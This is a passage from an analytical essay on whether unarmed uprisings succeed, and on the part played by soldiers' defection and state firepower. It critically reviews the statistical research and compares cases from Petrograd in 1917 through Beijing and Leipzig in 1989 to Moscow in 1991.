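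The exact number is not very reliable. The model has nine predictors and three possible outcomes, which is a lot to estimate from 94 campaigns, and a factor this large means that hardly any campaign failed once the security forces had defected. Coding a few cases differently could change the number substantially.

Defection also isn't necessary for success, since it occurred in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. The authors suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalty instead, as in several of the revolutions of 1989. The coding may also miss cases in which a ruler resigned because he knew his troops wouldn't fire, since he never gave an order for them to refuse.

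Studies disagree on whether unarmed crowds are better than armed rebels at producing defection, and the evidence is less clear than their summaries suggest. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) expected unarmed crowds to be better, but the difference they found could easily have been due to chance. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, concluded that nonviolent tactics are much more likely to lead to defection. Their definition may explain some of the disagreement, because it includes shirking and desertion, which the stricter 2008 definition mostly leaves out. Shirking is presumably easier in front of a crowd than in a firefight, where a soldier who holds his fire may die.

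### Which comes first, defection or victory?

Soldiers who join the winning side could produce a link between defection and success as strong as this one. Suppose that 50 of 100 unarmed campaigns win for reasons unrelated to the army, perhaps because the economy collapses and the ruling party gives up. The soldiers wait to see who is winning, then change sides before the end in 26 of the 50 winning campaigns, about the share in the real data. They also change sides in two of the losing campaigns because they misjudge the situation.

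The odds of winning would then be 26 to 2 with a defection and 24 to 48 without one, a ratio of 26. If only one army misjudged, the ratio would be 53. An estimate of 46 is therefore compatible with defection having no effect, provided soldiers are good at guessing who will win.

The 2008 data cannot rule this out. The variable records any defection up to the end of the campaign, so an army that changed sides on the first day is coded the same as one that did so an hour before the president fled. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality because it does not account for the order of events.

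The two explanations can also both be true of one uprising. In Granovetter's model, the first soldiers to refuse make refusal safer for the rest, and the last refuse after the outcome is already settled. A yes-or-no variable doesn't separate the early refusals, which help cause the outcome, from the late ones, which are mostly effects of it. Yearly data help with campaigns that last a decade but are too coarse when a government falls in two weeks. A better approach is to test whether features of the army that predate the uprising, such as how the ruler recruited and divided it, predict what the soldiers did.

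### Duration and mass killing

Unarmed campaigns are usually short. Violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long on average, according to Gates and colleagues. They found that brutal repression and widespread defection both end nonviolent campaigns quickly. In a long campaign, therefore, the state has often neither crushed the movement nor lost its own forces. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) reports similar results on speed from a study led by Ilker Kalin.

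Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, examined 250 violent and nonviolent insurrections between 1945 and 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns lose their advantage over time. The longer an unarmed campaign continues, the less likely it is to win in the time that remains, while armed rebellions succeed slowly but at a fairly constant rate. Williamson attributes the difference to participants going home and defections becoming less likely.

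Selection may explain part of the fall in success rates as campaigns continue. Suppose that half of all campaigns face brittle armies and have a 50 percent chance of winning each year, while the other half face solid armies and have a 5 percent chance. About 28 percent of campaigns win in the first year, and of those still going, 21 percent win in the second year and 15 percent in the third. The rate falls because most campaigns against brittle armies have already won, even though no campaign has weakened and no army has become more solid. Williamson tried to correct for selection by using a country's fertility rate as an instrument, meaning a variable that influences whether a campaign is violent but affects its outcome in no other way. This is a strong assumption, because fertility is also related to poverty and the number of young people, which could affect the outcome themselves.

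In *Nonviolent Resistance and the Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (2018), Evan Perkoski and Chenoweth studied uprisings between 1955 and 2013. Mass killings, defined as a government's intentional killing of at least 1,000 civilians, occurred in 23 percent of nonviolent uprisings and 68 percent of violent ones. Among nonviolent uprisings, mass killings were least likely where the campaign had won defections from the military and received no material aid from abroad.

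A longer conflict gives a government more time to kill 1,000 people. If the monthly risk were the same in both kinds of uprising, and violent ones lasted two and a half times as long, a 23 percent risk would grow to about 48 percent. By this rough estimate, duration could account for a bit more than half of the difference in percentage points. The rest may arise because soldiers are less willing to kill unarmed people, or because governments see less need for it.

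The 23 percent figure matters more here because it means that in nearly a quarter of unarmed uprisings, the state found enough people to kill civilians by the thousand. The claim that soldiers will not do this can therefore be true only of some armies in some circumstances.

### Controlling for state capability

None of the regressions in the 2008 article includes a measure of the state's weapons. For their book, Chenoweth and Stephan added a control for the capabilities of the target state, the Correlates of War project's Composite Index of National Capability. The index is an average of six shares:

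CINC = (*TP* + *UP* + *IS* + *EC* + *MP* + *ME*) / 6

The letter pairs stand for the country's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure.

Scholars designed the index to compare states with one another, and it is a poor measure of the force a crowd faces. Four of its six components are not military. The other two cover submarines and air defence, which are useless for clearing a square, and generally omit the interior ministry's riot vehicles and telephone intercepts. The index also rises with a country's size. If a country of 100 million and a country of 1 million have identical police, equipment and income per head, the larger one scores a hundred times higher, although a protester in either capital meets the same force.

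The index also cannot measure a general advance in technology, because each component is a share of a world total. If every government doubled its stock of armoured vehicles and drones, and no government's share of world military spending changed, no score would change. This makes the index nearly unsuitable for studying whether better weapons change the outcome of uprisings.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models and reproduced their coefficients. In the three models that cover all 323 campaigns, nonviolence roughly triples the odds of success. The two fullest models add capability together with regime type, population, participation, repression and the campaign's goal, but only 134 campaigns have complete data for these models.

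In the first of the two, nonviolence multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 7.4. After adding controls for continent and decade, the estimate falls to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.8. The advantage therefore becomes very uncertain, but capability may not be the reason, since several controls were added at once.

One of those controls, campaign size, is questionable if the aim is to measure the whole effect of nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns win largely because they attract more people, so comparing campaigns of equal size removes much of the advantage their theory predicts. If they are right, the coefficient should be smaller in that comparison.

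### Disputes over the nonviolent advantage

The book marked three coefficients as highly statistically significant, though none was significant by itself. According to a footnote, nonviolence and participation were jointly significant. Dworschak noted the discrepancy in 2023 and argued that the findings were inconclusive, but said this did not mean that civil resistance does not work.

Crabtree and Holbein's broader critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, followed in the spring of 2026. They concluded that the book misreported some results in ways that made the data look more favourable to civil resistance than they were. They also found that modest changes to the models alter the results, that an unmeasured factor could explain the results, and that the book's instrumental-variable models need implausible assumptions and give unstable estimates. In their view, the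 cross-national evidence provides no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. They add that they have not shown that nonviolence backfires.

Stephan and Chenoweth issued an erratum and thirteen pages of corrected tables for the book in April 2026. In August they answered with a working paper, which Chenoweth lists as *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The dispute is only months old, so it is too early to treat either paper as conclusive.

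An older complaint is that the data omit some campaigns. Historians are most likely to overlook failed nonviolent campaigns, because violence and victory both attract attention. Dworschak reports that Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 campaigns in South America that should have been in the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had omitted some cases but thought that Lehoucq might have used different criteria. Alexei Anisin called the data "adversely incomplete", because they leave out successful violent revolutions as well as failed nonviolent ones.

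Unrecorded failures threaten some results more than others. Dworschak added invented failures to the fullest models and found that, on average, a single extra failed nonviolent campaign could overturn the main finding. That finding was barely statistically significant to begin with, and overturning it would mean losing confidence in the nonviolent advantage, not showing that violence works better. The simple difference between the success rates, 53 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones, is much sturdier. Lowering the nonviolent rate to 26 percent would require discovering slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than there are nonviolent campaigns already in the data. Discovering unrecorded violent victories would also narrow the gap.

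Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley object to dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), they studied "unarmed collective violence", such as rioting and attacks on police stations, and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. If they are right, some victories classified as nonviolent in NAVCO were partly due to people who fought the police with whatever they could pick up. Chenoweth argues instead that violent fringes make repression easier to justify and tend to lower a movement's chances of success.

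This disagreement matters more to activists choosing tactics than to the question of what role weapons play. An army still far outguns a crowd with stones, so if the crowd wins, either the state's forces did not fully use their weapons or the weapons were not enough. Rioting might contribute by exhausting the police, forcing the ruler to call in soldiers who are less used to policing crowds.

Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that nonviolent campaigns by excluded ethnic groups succeed less often. Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum re-analysed their data and confirmed the general direction, though the size and significance of the effects changed with some of the checks. The pattern would fit Martin's criticism of Sharp, that a ruler may need the consent of only part of the population, and the idea that soldiers find it easier to shoot at people they do not regard as their own.

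The critics have shown that the 53 percent success rate cannot be treated as the effect of choosing nonviolence, but they have not shown that unarmed campaigns rarely win. In every replication, several dozen of these campaigns defeated states with overwhelming military superiority.

### Participation and the 3.5 percent rule

The best-known number in this field is 3.5 percent. Chenoweth observed that, among campaigns up to 2006, no government had withstood one in which at least that share of the population took part at its peak. In a country of 10 million, that is 350,000 people. Most successful campaigns never reached this level, so it is not a minimum for success.

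Chenoweth later added cautions to the rule in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), including two exceptions. Campaigns in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011 passed the threshold and failed. Bahrain is the more informative case because virtually every soldier there obeyed orders. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that very large crowds won elsewhere partly because the soldiers they faced were less obedient.

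The 3.5 percent rule is also subject to reverse causation. Joining a protest is safer when the government looks likely to fall, so a campaign may pass 3.5 percent because it is already winning. The same turnout against a confident government would not necessarily produce the same result.

### The decline since 2010

Between the 1960s and about 2010, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 percent and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. It has since fallen below 34 percent. Chenoweth counted 96 new unarmed campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before.

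The success rate can fall without the number of victories falling. If 40 to 65 percent of the 60 earlier campaigns succeeded, there were 24 to 39 victories, and a third of the 96 later campaigns is 32. Unarmed campaigns may therefore have brought down about as many governments as before, while many more campaigns failed. Phones and social media make it easier to start a campaign, so the later count could include weaker campaigns that would once have gone no further than talk among friends.

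The average size of campaigns has fallen too. Peak participation averaged about 2 percent of the population in the 1980s and 2.7 percent in the 1990s, but only 1.3 percent since 2010. In the hypothetical country of 10 million with 200,000 soldiers and police, the average campaign would have had 270,000 participants in the 1990s, more than the security forces, but only 130,000 since 2010. A few enormous campaigns can pull up an average, so the size of the typical campaign may have changed less than these averages.

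Chenoweth thinks that changes in the movements explain most of the decline. They are smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, which do a regime more damage. They organise online, which gathers people quickly but builds few lasting organisations and exposes members to surveillance. The share of nonviolent movements with violent flanks also rose, from 30–35 percent in earlier decades to more than half.

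Rival explanations attribute the change to the state. Governments may have learned from earlier uprisings to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, describes elected leaders who have adopted administrative and preemptive repression from autocracies. He also stresses that polarisation makes broad coalitions hard to build, because many voters support the leader the protesters oppose. Others suggest that the regimes still standing are the toughest ones. Chenoweth answers that observers called Sudan's government resilient until it fell in 2019 and weak afterwards.

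The American retreat from promoting democracy is a fairly weak explanation for the decline, though some people blame it. Chenoweth says the retreat accelerated after Donald Trump's election in 2016, but the decline had begun before then. Chenoweth adds that the United States had often installed autocrats and had less influence over its allies than these people assume.

It is much harder to tell whether movements have become weaker or states have become better at countering them, because each of the symptoms could have either cause. A march may be small because the organisers did a poor job or because the police arrested them the week before. A violent flank may come from indiscipline or from an informer who supplies petrol bombs, as Chenoweth's own account of infiltration allows. Falling participation is therefore not evidence against state learning, and may be a result of it.

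Participation in unarmed campaigns began to fall in the 2000s, but their success rate dropped only after 2010, so size alone does not explain the decline very well. The success rate of armed rebellions has been falling since the 1970s and is now 8 percent, which overreliance on social media cannot explain. Stronger states would explain both declines. But armed groups also lost foreign sponsors when the Cold War ended, and the 2008 article found that foreign state support nearly tripled an armed campaign's odds of success while doing nothing for nonviolent ones. The two declines could therefore have separate causes.

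A good test would need data on arrests, infiltration and surveillance from before each campaign began, and ideally also from countries where no campaign began. Without such data, better state technology remains a plausible contributor to the decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it contributed.

### How many movements fail now

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab states that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90 percent of cases since 2010, a far bleaker figure than the 34 percent. It does not list the cases or define defeat alongside the claim.

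Recent failures alone can hardly account for the difference. If a third of the 96 campaigns launched in the 2010s succeeded, there were 32 successes. For those to be only 10 percent of all campaigns since 2010, another 224 campaigns would have had to begin after 2019 and all of them fail, but the 2025 campaign in Madagascar succeeded.

The two figures probably measure different things. A campaign that removes a ruler is a success under NAVCO's definition, but someone asking whether it brought democracy may call it a failure. The Lab may also include movements that defend democratic institutions without trying to bring down the government, and it may count partial concessions as failures.

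Until the Lab publishes its cases, the rates through 2019 are safer to use for the narrower question of whether unarmed people can remove a government. Chenoweth lists a NAVCO version that runs through 2021 but gives no release date, and its data would still end before the uprisings in Madagascar and Iran.

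## Twentieth-century uprisings compared

The datasets record whether soldiers disobeyed orders, but rarely when they did, or whether the same soldiers had fired on a crowd the day before. Histories of individual uprisings can supply these details. In the eight cases below, from Petrograd in 1917 to Moscow in 1991, the state's forces were far better armed than the people they faced, at least at first.

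### Petrograd, 1917

In February 1917 (March by the Western calendar), a strike by women textile workers and anger over bread shortages brought crowds into the centre of Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The city had about 2.4 million inhabitants and a garrison of roughly 180,000 soldiers, or 75 for every 1,000 people. Most of the soldiers were recruits and convalescents in overcrowded barracks, waiting to go to the front. The commanders planned to handle disorder with police, Cossack cavalry and perhaps 12,000 of the garrison's soldiers, less than a tenth of the total, drawn mainly from the detachments in which regiments trained their sergeants.

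By 25 February more than 200,000 workers were on strike, and that evening Tsar Nicholas II telegraphed an order to end the disorders the next day. The troops obeyed at first, and on 26 February the training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment killed about forty people in one square. The following morning the same detachment refused to go out again, killed its commanding officer and marched to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other regiments. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *The February Revolution* (1981) estimates the number of mutineers on 27 February at about 10,000 in the morning, more than 25,000 in the afternoon and more than 66,000 by the evening.

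This is close to a pure cascade, and it began among the men the commanders trusted most. A dataset that includes only the army's first response would classify the army as obedient.

By that night the district commander had perhaps 1,500 loyal men left, with machine guns and a few artillery pieces. They might have held off unarmed strikers, but they could not hold the city against tens of thousands of soldiers with army rifles and civilians who had looted the arsenal, and they dispersed the next day. Nicholas sent troops from the front, but his senior generals wanted to keep the army fighting Germany and thought he had become an obstacle. They halted the expedition and advised him to abdicate, which he did on 2 March. Without the war, the garrison would have been smaller and its men would not have faced transfer to the trenches.

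### Amritsar and Peshawar

At Amritsar, in the Punjab, on 13 April 1919, a very small force kept firing on an unarmed crowd, something the Petrograd garrison had refused to do. Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer had banned gatherings after a riot in which a mob killed five Europeans. When he heard of a meeting in the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled open space with few exits, he went there with ninety Gurkha and Indian soldiers, fifty of whom carried magazine rifles. Most estimates of the crowd range from 10,000 to 20,000. Dyer gave no warning, and the fifty riflemen fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes, an average of 33 each.

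The government counted 379 dead, while the Indian National Congress put the number at about 1,000. Dyer had also brought two armoured cars with machine guns, but the cars were too wide for the entrance. He told the Hunter Committee, the official inquiry, that he would probably have used the guns if the cars could have got in.

Every soldier at Amritsar seems to have obeyed the order to fire. Given that obedience, magazine rifles and the walled enclosure decided the result, although there were only 5 to 9 soldiers per 1,000 people in the crowd. The government fared worse in the longer contest over British rule. The massacre turned many moderate Indians against the British, and Congress began a campaign of mass non-cooperation the next year. Independence came only in 1947, after another world war, so Amritsar alone explains little of it.

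Eleven years later, on 23 April 1930, crowds filled the bazaars of Peshawar, near the Afghan border, after the British arrested local nationalist leaders. Armoured cars drove into the crowd and troops fired. Officials acknowledged about thirty deaths, while Indian accounts give figures in the hundreds. Two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to take part. According to Indian accounts, they refused an order to fire that day, but according to the official version, they refused to return to the city the next day. The Garhwalis were Hindus and most of the crowd were Muslims, so shared religion can't explain the refusal.

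The British pulled their troops out of the city for about ten days, then sent in other units and retook it. A court martial sentenced seventeen of the Garhwalis, one of them to transportation for life. Their refusal made them heroes to Indian nationalists, but the two platoons were a tiny fraction of the army, which had plenty of other regiments to send. The government could manage without them, much as the invented state with *k* = 20 could manage with most of its army staying at home.

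### Iran, 1978–79

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the shah of Iran, had more than 400,000 men in his armed forces, about 11 per 1,000 inhabitants, and some of the best American and British equipment, bought with oil money. Much of it, such as heavy tanks and F-14 fighters, was meant for a war with the Soviet Union or Iraq. His soldiers had little training or equipment for controlling crowds, so a commander who wanted to clear a street often had to choose between using rifles and doing nothing.

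On 8 September 1978, hours after the government declared martial law, troops fired on a crowd in Jaleh Square in Tehran. Officials announced 87 deaths, while opponents claimed there were thousands. The Iranian researcher Emadeddin Baghi later used the Islamic Republic's records of its martyrs to count 88 deaths in the city that day. The lower figures are more credible because the new government had a strong incentive to find more victims.

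The movement continued after the shooting. Oil workers went on strike that autumn, and soldiers couldn't make them pump oil. In December, marches on two religious holidays drew several million people across the country. Charles Kurzman estimates in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that more than 10 percent of the population may have taken part in the revolution, though nobody counted these crowds precisely.

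The shah hesitated throughout. He was ill with cancer, received mixed advice from Washington, and told visitors that he would not keep his throne by slaughtering his people. He left on 16 January 1979. Conscripts had been deserting in growing numbers. On 9 February, air force technicians who supported Ayatollah Khomeini began to fight the Imperial Guard at a Tehran air base, and they gave weapons to civilians. Two days later, military commanders declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks.

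The shah had been gone for almost four weeks when the army declared its neutrality. The declaration is famous as the moment when the army let the monarchy fall, but the commanders were mostly recognising a defeat. The earlier desertions, and the generals' worry that their conscripts would join the crowds, are better evidence that obedience affected the result. Even so, the army might have killed far more people in the autumn if the shah had told it to.

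### Manila, 1986

In the confrontation where Chenoweth describes halted tanks, the opposition also had soldiers. On 22 February 1986 the defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of staff, Fidel Ramos, broke with Ferdinand Marcos after he had plainly rigged an election. They had only a few hundred armed men, in two camps on either side of a highway. A surprise assault that night would probably have beaten them, but Marcos waited, and the Catholic archbishop, Cardinal Jaime Sin, called people into the road by radio. Estimates of the crowd over the next three days range from several hundred thousand to two million.

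A marine column with armoured vehicles stopped in front of this crowd on 23 February. Early the next day, helicopter gunships ordered to attack the rebels landed in the rebel camp instead, and their crews defected. This gave the rebels aircraft, and Marcos could not be sure that his remaining aircrews would obey him. Units around the country declared their support for the rebels, and on 25 February the Americans flew Marcos out.

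Marcos's orders were inconsistent. His commanders ordered attacks, but on live television he told his chief of staff, Fabian Ver, not to attack. He may have meant this, or he may have been performing for Washington, which had warned him against using heavy weapons. The crowd made it impossible to attack the mutineers without killing thousands of civilians, many of them nuns and families in plain view. This gave the rest of the armed forces time to decide which side to take. Without the mutineers, the crowd would have been in a much weaker position.

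### Beijing, May and June 1989

The Chinese government survived even though Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army near Beijing, refused orders. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that six hours of footage of his secret trial leaked in November 2025. Before then, most accounts of what he had done rested on hearsay.

Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is an English transcript of the proceedings. On 18 May 1989 Xu received orders to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May, with weapons and ammunition. He asked what "other weapons" meant and was told heavy machine guns. His notes from the briefing recorded a plan to deploy 50,000 troops in all.

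Xu objected that this was a mass political movement that needed a political solution. He said that if the leadership had to use force, police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. In a war the battle lines are clear, he said, but here good and bad people were mixed together. He then passed the order on to the army's political commissar by telephone. He told the court that his unit should carry out the order resolutely but that he personally was unwilling to take part.

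Xu's trial contradicts parts of the legend. Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, points out that Xu denied having refused, and that fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops. He also issued instructions on how to prepare. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, had already decided the previous night to remove him. At the trial Xu said only that a written order would be better because he had a poor memory, whereas in the popular story he rejected the order because it was not in writing. He may have played down some of what he had said because he was facing prison. The court reportedly sentenced him to five years.

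Xu committed what Chenoweth calls outright disobedience, but he acted alone, and his 15,000 men went without him. He did not contact the students, keep the order from his officers or ask them to follow him. The prosecutors could show only political damage, such as foreign news reports and leaflets in Tiananmen Square that called him a hero.

The army's first attempt to reach the centre of Beijing, on 20 May 1989, failed. Residents surrounded the columns and blocked the roads, and the soldiers had orders not to shoot. For about three days many of them sat in their trucks while people gave them food and water and explained why they should go home. Some began to lose the will to continue. The army withdrew by 24 May, and its officers spent the next ten days or so keeping the men apart from civilians and teaching them that a counter-revolutionary riot was under way. More units arrived, and estimates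 of the total range from 180,000 to 250,000 troops, drawn from more than half of the country's army corps.

On the night of 3 June the leadership ordered the troops to reach the square by a fixed time and let them use any means to clear the way. The 38th Army, under an acting commander, came in from the west. Its soldiers met barricades of buses and people throwing bricks, and fired first in the air and then into the crowd. People set fire to armoured vehicles with petrol, and by one count destroyed 47 armoured personnel carriers on a two-mile stretch of the route. The troops still reached the square in the early hours and had cleared it by dawn.

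The number of dead is still disputed. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years*, the Communist Party soon settled on 200, plus 23 soldiers and armed police, while a doctor with links to the Chinese Red Cross told the American embassy that around 2,600 had died. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Tiananmen Square* cites a British ambassador's cable of 5 June that put the toll as high as 10,000. That figure deserves less weight because nobody could have counted the dead by then, a day after the killing. The Nation's *Remembering Tiananmen Square* suggests perhaps a thousand and says that most were workers and other residents who died on the western approach roads, rather than students in the square.

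Several other officers avoided the fighting. The commander of the 116th Division reportedly pretended that his radio had failed and kept most of his men in the eastern suburbs. Part of an armoured division stopped for thirteen hours in front of a barricade because its commanders would not harm the civilians there. Declassified American cables published by the National Security Archive support the view that officers and ordinary soldiers had qualms about using lethal force, though according to one cable, reluctance does not always mean disobedience. In Beijing, many soldiers seem to have disliked the order, but too few acted on that dislike to stop it.

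Poor training probably raised the death toll. Neither the troops nor their officers knew how to suppress a disturbance with minimum bloodshed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Captain Yang De'an of the armed police wrote afterwards that it was "hard to distinguish foes from friends", as quoted in the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*. Xu had warned his superiors of much the same problem on 18 May.

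### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

Four months later the East German leadership seemed ready to copy Beijing. On 9 October Erich Honecker, the party leader, met a visiting member of China's Politburo and compared the protests at home with the "counterrevolutionary rebellion in Beijing" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). That evening opponents of the regime planned to march through Leipzig, a city of about half a million people, as they had on previous Mondays. Local newspapers had printed threats, and rumours spread that the police would have live ammunition.

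The historian Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999) gives the most detailed account of the state's preparations. The authorities assembled about 8,000 men from the police, the interior ministry's reserves, the Stasi (the secret police), factory militias and the army. They also sent some 5,000 party members and officials to argue with the crowd. The forces were to prevent people from gathering or, if that failed, to split the march, surround or smash its parts, and arrest the ringleaders. Stasi officers had orders to carry their pistols at all times, but the plan was for a police operation, not a massacre.

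The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators. More than 70,000 came, many of them within about a quarter of an hour, while interior ministry officials in Berlin watched on a live television link without sound. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister to agree that the police should switch to protecting themselves. The acting local party secretary, Helmut Hackenberg, ordered the forces to act only if attacked, and nobody attacked them. Hackenberg had asked Egon Krenz, a senior Politburo member in Berlin, whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned, but the marchers had already passed the station by the time Krenz called back.

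Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the retreat in Leipzig. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, the police chief proposed a retreat, Honecker could not be reached by telephone, and the acting secretary took it upon himself to revoke the order to act. Hertle gives the interior minister a larger part. A document collection at the National Security Archive treats the outcome as a choice to follow Soviet advice against force rather than China's example. These accounts are compatible if Moscow's attitude made everyone in the chain of command less willing to give the order, and the men in Leipzig then had to decide before anyone in Berlin would.

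Nobody ordered the soldiers in Leipzig to shoot, although accounts often say they refused to. The clearest sign of defection was low attendance in the factory militia. Hertle reports that five of its units turned up at between 40 and 58 percent of strength because the other members had stayed at home or joined the protesters. If each unit nominally had a hundred men, as their name suggests, about 250 were missing out of a force of 8,000. The state could easily spare them, but their absence may have mattered more as a warning to commanders about what the others would do. Kuran thought no ruler could reliably judge such hidden loyalties.

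Hertle attributes the outcome mainly to the size of the crowd, which he thinks broke the security forces' will to act. The 8,000 police and militia, outnumbered nine to one, could not push the marchers off the ring road by police methods, though they could have cleared it with rifles. Whether a force is large enough therefore depends on which weapons the government will let it use, and on 9 October the authorities had prepared to use only the milder ones.

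### Why the two outcomes of 1989 differed

The two cities had similar force ratios by the usual measure, security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. Leipzig had 16, and Beijing, with about 10 million people, had 18 to 25. Both governments had armoured vehicles and automatic weapons, and neither crowd had any at first. The technology gap and the force ratio therefore explain little of the difference in outcomes.

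The better comparison may be between Leipzig on 9 October and Beijing on 20 May. In both cities, a very large and mostly peaceful crowd faced forces that had no permission to shoot, and the forces gave way. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, then replaced the wavering general, brought in troops from distant provinces, isolated them from the residents and tried again with permission to kill. Honecker instead signed an order on 13 October that in principle forbade the use of firearms against demonstrators. The following Monday about 120,000 people marched in Leipzig, and on 18 October he was out of office. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November.

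Deng had several advantages unrelated to his soldiers' loyalty. He was a revolutionary veteran whom senior officers regarded as their natural leader. Torigian notes that seven retired generals and two retired marshals asked for a peaceful solution, and that the party's general secretary would not enforce martial law, yet none openly resisted Deng's decision. China also had no foreign patron to consult, whereas East Germany had depended on Soviet troops since 1953, when Soviet tanks put down an uprising there. In 1989 several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers stayed in their East German bases, and Honecker's colleagues knew they would get no help if a massacre set off unrest they couldn't put down.

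In an internal speech that Torigian quotes, Xi Jinping told officers that the party survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal and "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". The court martial of Xu, one of the army's best-known generals, shows that this is untrue. A leader would also say this to discourage officers from imitating Xu, so the speech is weak evidence about 1989, though it does show what Xi thinks a government should worry about.

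### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, and the next morning it declared a state of emergency. It sent troops into Moscow, usually estimated at about 4,000 soldiers with some 350 tanks and 300 armoured personnel carriers. The city had about 9 million inhabitants, so there was less than one soldier for every 2,000 people. The use of so much armour with so little infantry suggests that the plotters wanted to frighten people more than to fight them.

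Tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament of the Russian republic, where the republic's elected president, Boris Yeltsin, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup. A battalion commander brought about ten tanks over to Yeltsin's side, though they apparently had no ammunition. The plotters planned an assault for the night of 20 August, but the KGB's special forces and several generals balked. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles that night, and in the morning the defence minister withdrew the troops.

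Some of the officers later said they had refused an order to storm the building, while other participants said the final order never came. Kuran's argument is a reason to treat the officers' version with caution. Yeltsin gave soldiers a rival authority with a legal claim on their obedience, which Xu Qinxian and the Garhwal riflemen lacked. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains coups as coordination games in which officers try to join whichever side they think the other officers will join. On this view, the picture of Yeltsin on the tank mattered because it showed every unit that the committee was not in control, and a crowd in front of a building helps to show the same thing.

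### The cases side by side

The force ratios below are rough and measure different things, because historians rarely report them in a common form.

| Case | Technology gap | Force ratio | Defection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd 1917 | Wide until soldiers brought their weapons over | 75 per 1,000 inhabitants; about 5 thought reliable | Most of the garrison, within days | Tsar abdicated |
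| Amritsar 1919 | Wide: magazine rifles | 5–9 per 1,000 in the crowd | None known | Hundreds killed; British rule lasted until 1947 |
| Peshawar 1930 | Wide: rifles, armoured cars | Unknown | Two platoons | British left the city, then retook it |
| Iran 1978–79 | Very wide until February 1979 | 11 per 1,000 inhabitants | Desertions, a mutiny, then neutrality | Monarchy fell |
| Manila 1986 | Wide, but the crowd had armed allies | Unknown | A few hundred men, then most units | Marcos fled |
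| Beijing 1989 | Very wide | 18–25 per 1,000 inhabitants | One general, scattered evasion | Government survived |
| Leipzig 1989 | Very wide, mostly unused | 16 per 1,000 inhabitants | Absent militiamen; nobody ordered the forces to fire | March went ahead; Honecker fell in nine days |
| Moscow 1991 | Very wide | Under 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants | One battalion; special forces balked | Coup collapsed |

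The table shows no simple relationship between force ratio and outcome. The government fell in Petrograd, where the ratio was highest, while fifty riflemen were enough at Amritsar. The extent of defection fits the outcomes better but does not fully account for them. The refusals in Peshawar and Beijing failed because the state could replace the men who refused. In Leipzig, the men may have been willing to obey, but the order never came. Rulers' readiness to kill is therefore a separate factor, though it is hard to separate from obedience in practice, since a leader who doubts that his troops will obey has a reason to find moral objections to killing.

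These eight cases cannot settle much. They are famous because they were dramatic, so they leave out marches that the police dispersed early, as do the datasets. Other conditions also varied along with soldiers' obedience. Russia was losing a war, Iran's economy had stopped, and Washington or Moscow had become less supportive of the rulers in Tehran, Manila and East Berlin. Any of these conditions might have brought down a government and also persuaded its soldiers to abandon it.

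Beijing in 1989 offers the best support for the view that weapons decide the outcome. The government won even though more than a million people demonstrated in mid-May, leaders at the top of the party dissented openly, Xu, the commander of the elite 38th Army, refused his orders, and soldiers had begun to sympathise with the crowd. Most of the dead fell along the western route, which the 38th Army took. If that army came in with the 15,000 men in Xu's original order, roughly 6 to 8 percent of the troops around the capital did the decisive part of the shooting. With muskets, they might not have got past the burning buses. Automatic rifles and armoured vehicles let this small share of the force overcome the resistance while other units stalled, hid or merely surrounded the square.

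On 20 May, however, crowds had stopped the same army on the same roads with the same equipment, because it would not or could not shoot. Beijing is therefore evidence that a state with modern weapons needs only a small share of its troops to be loyal, but not that it can do without loyal troops altogether. The size of that share is uncertain, because nobody outside the Chinese army knows how many soldiers on the western route fired into the crowd and how many fired over it.

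## Uprisings from 2011 to 2026 compared

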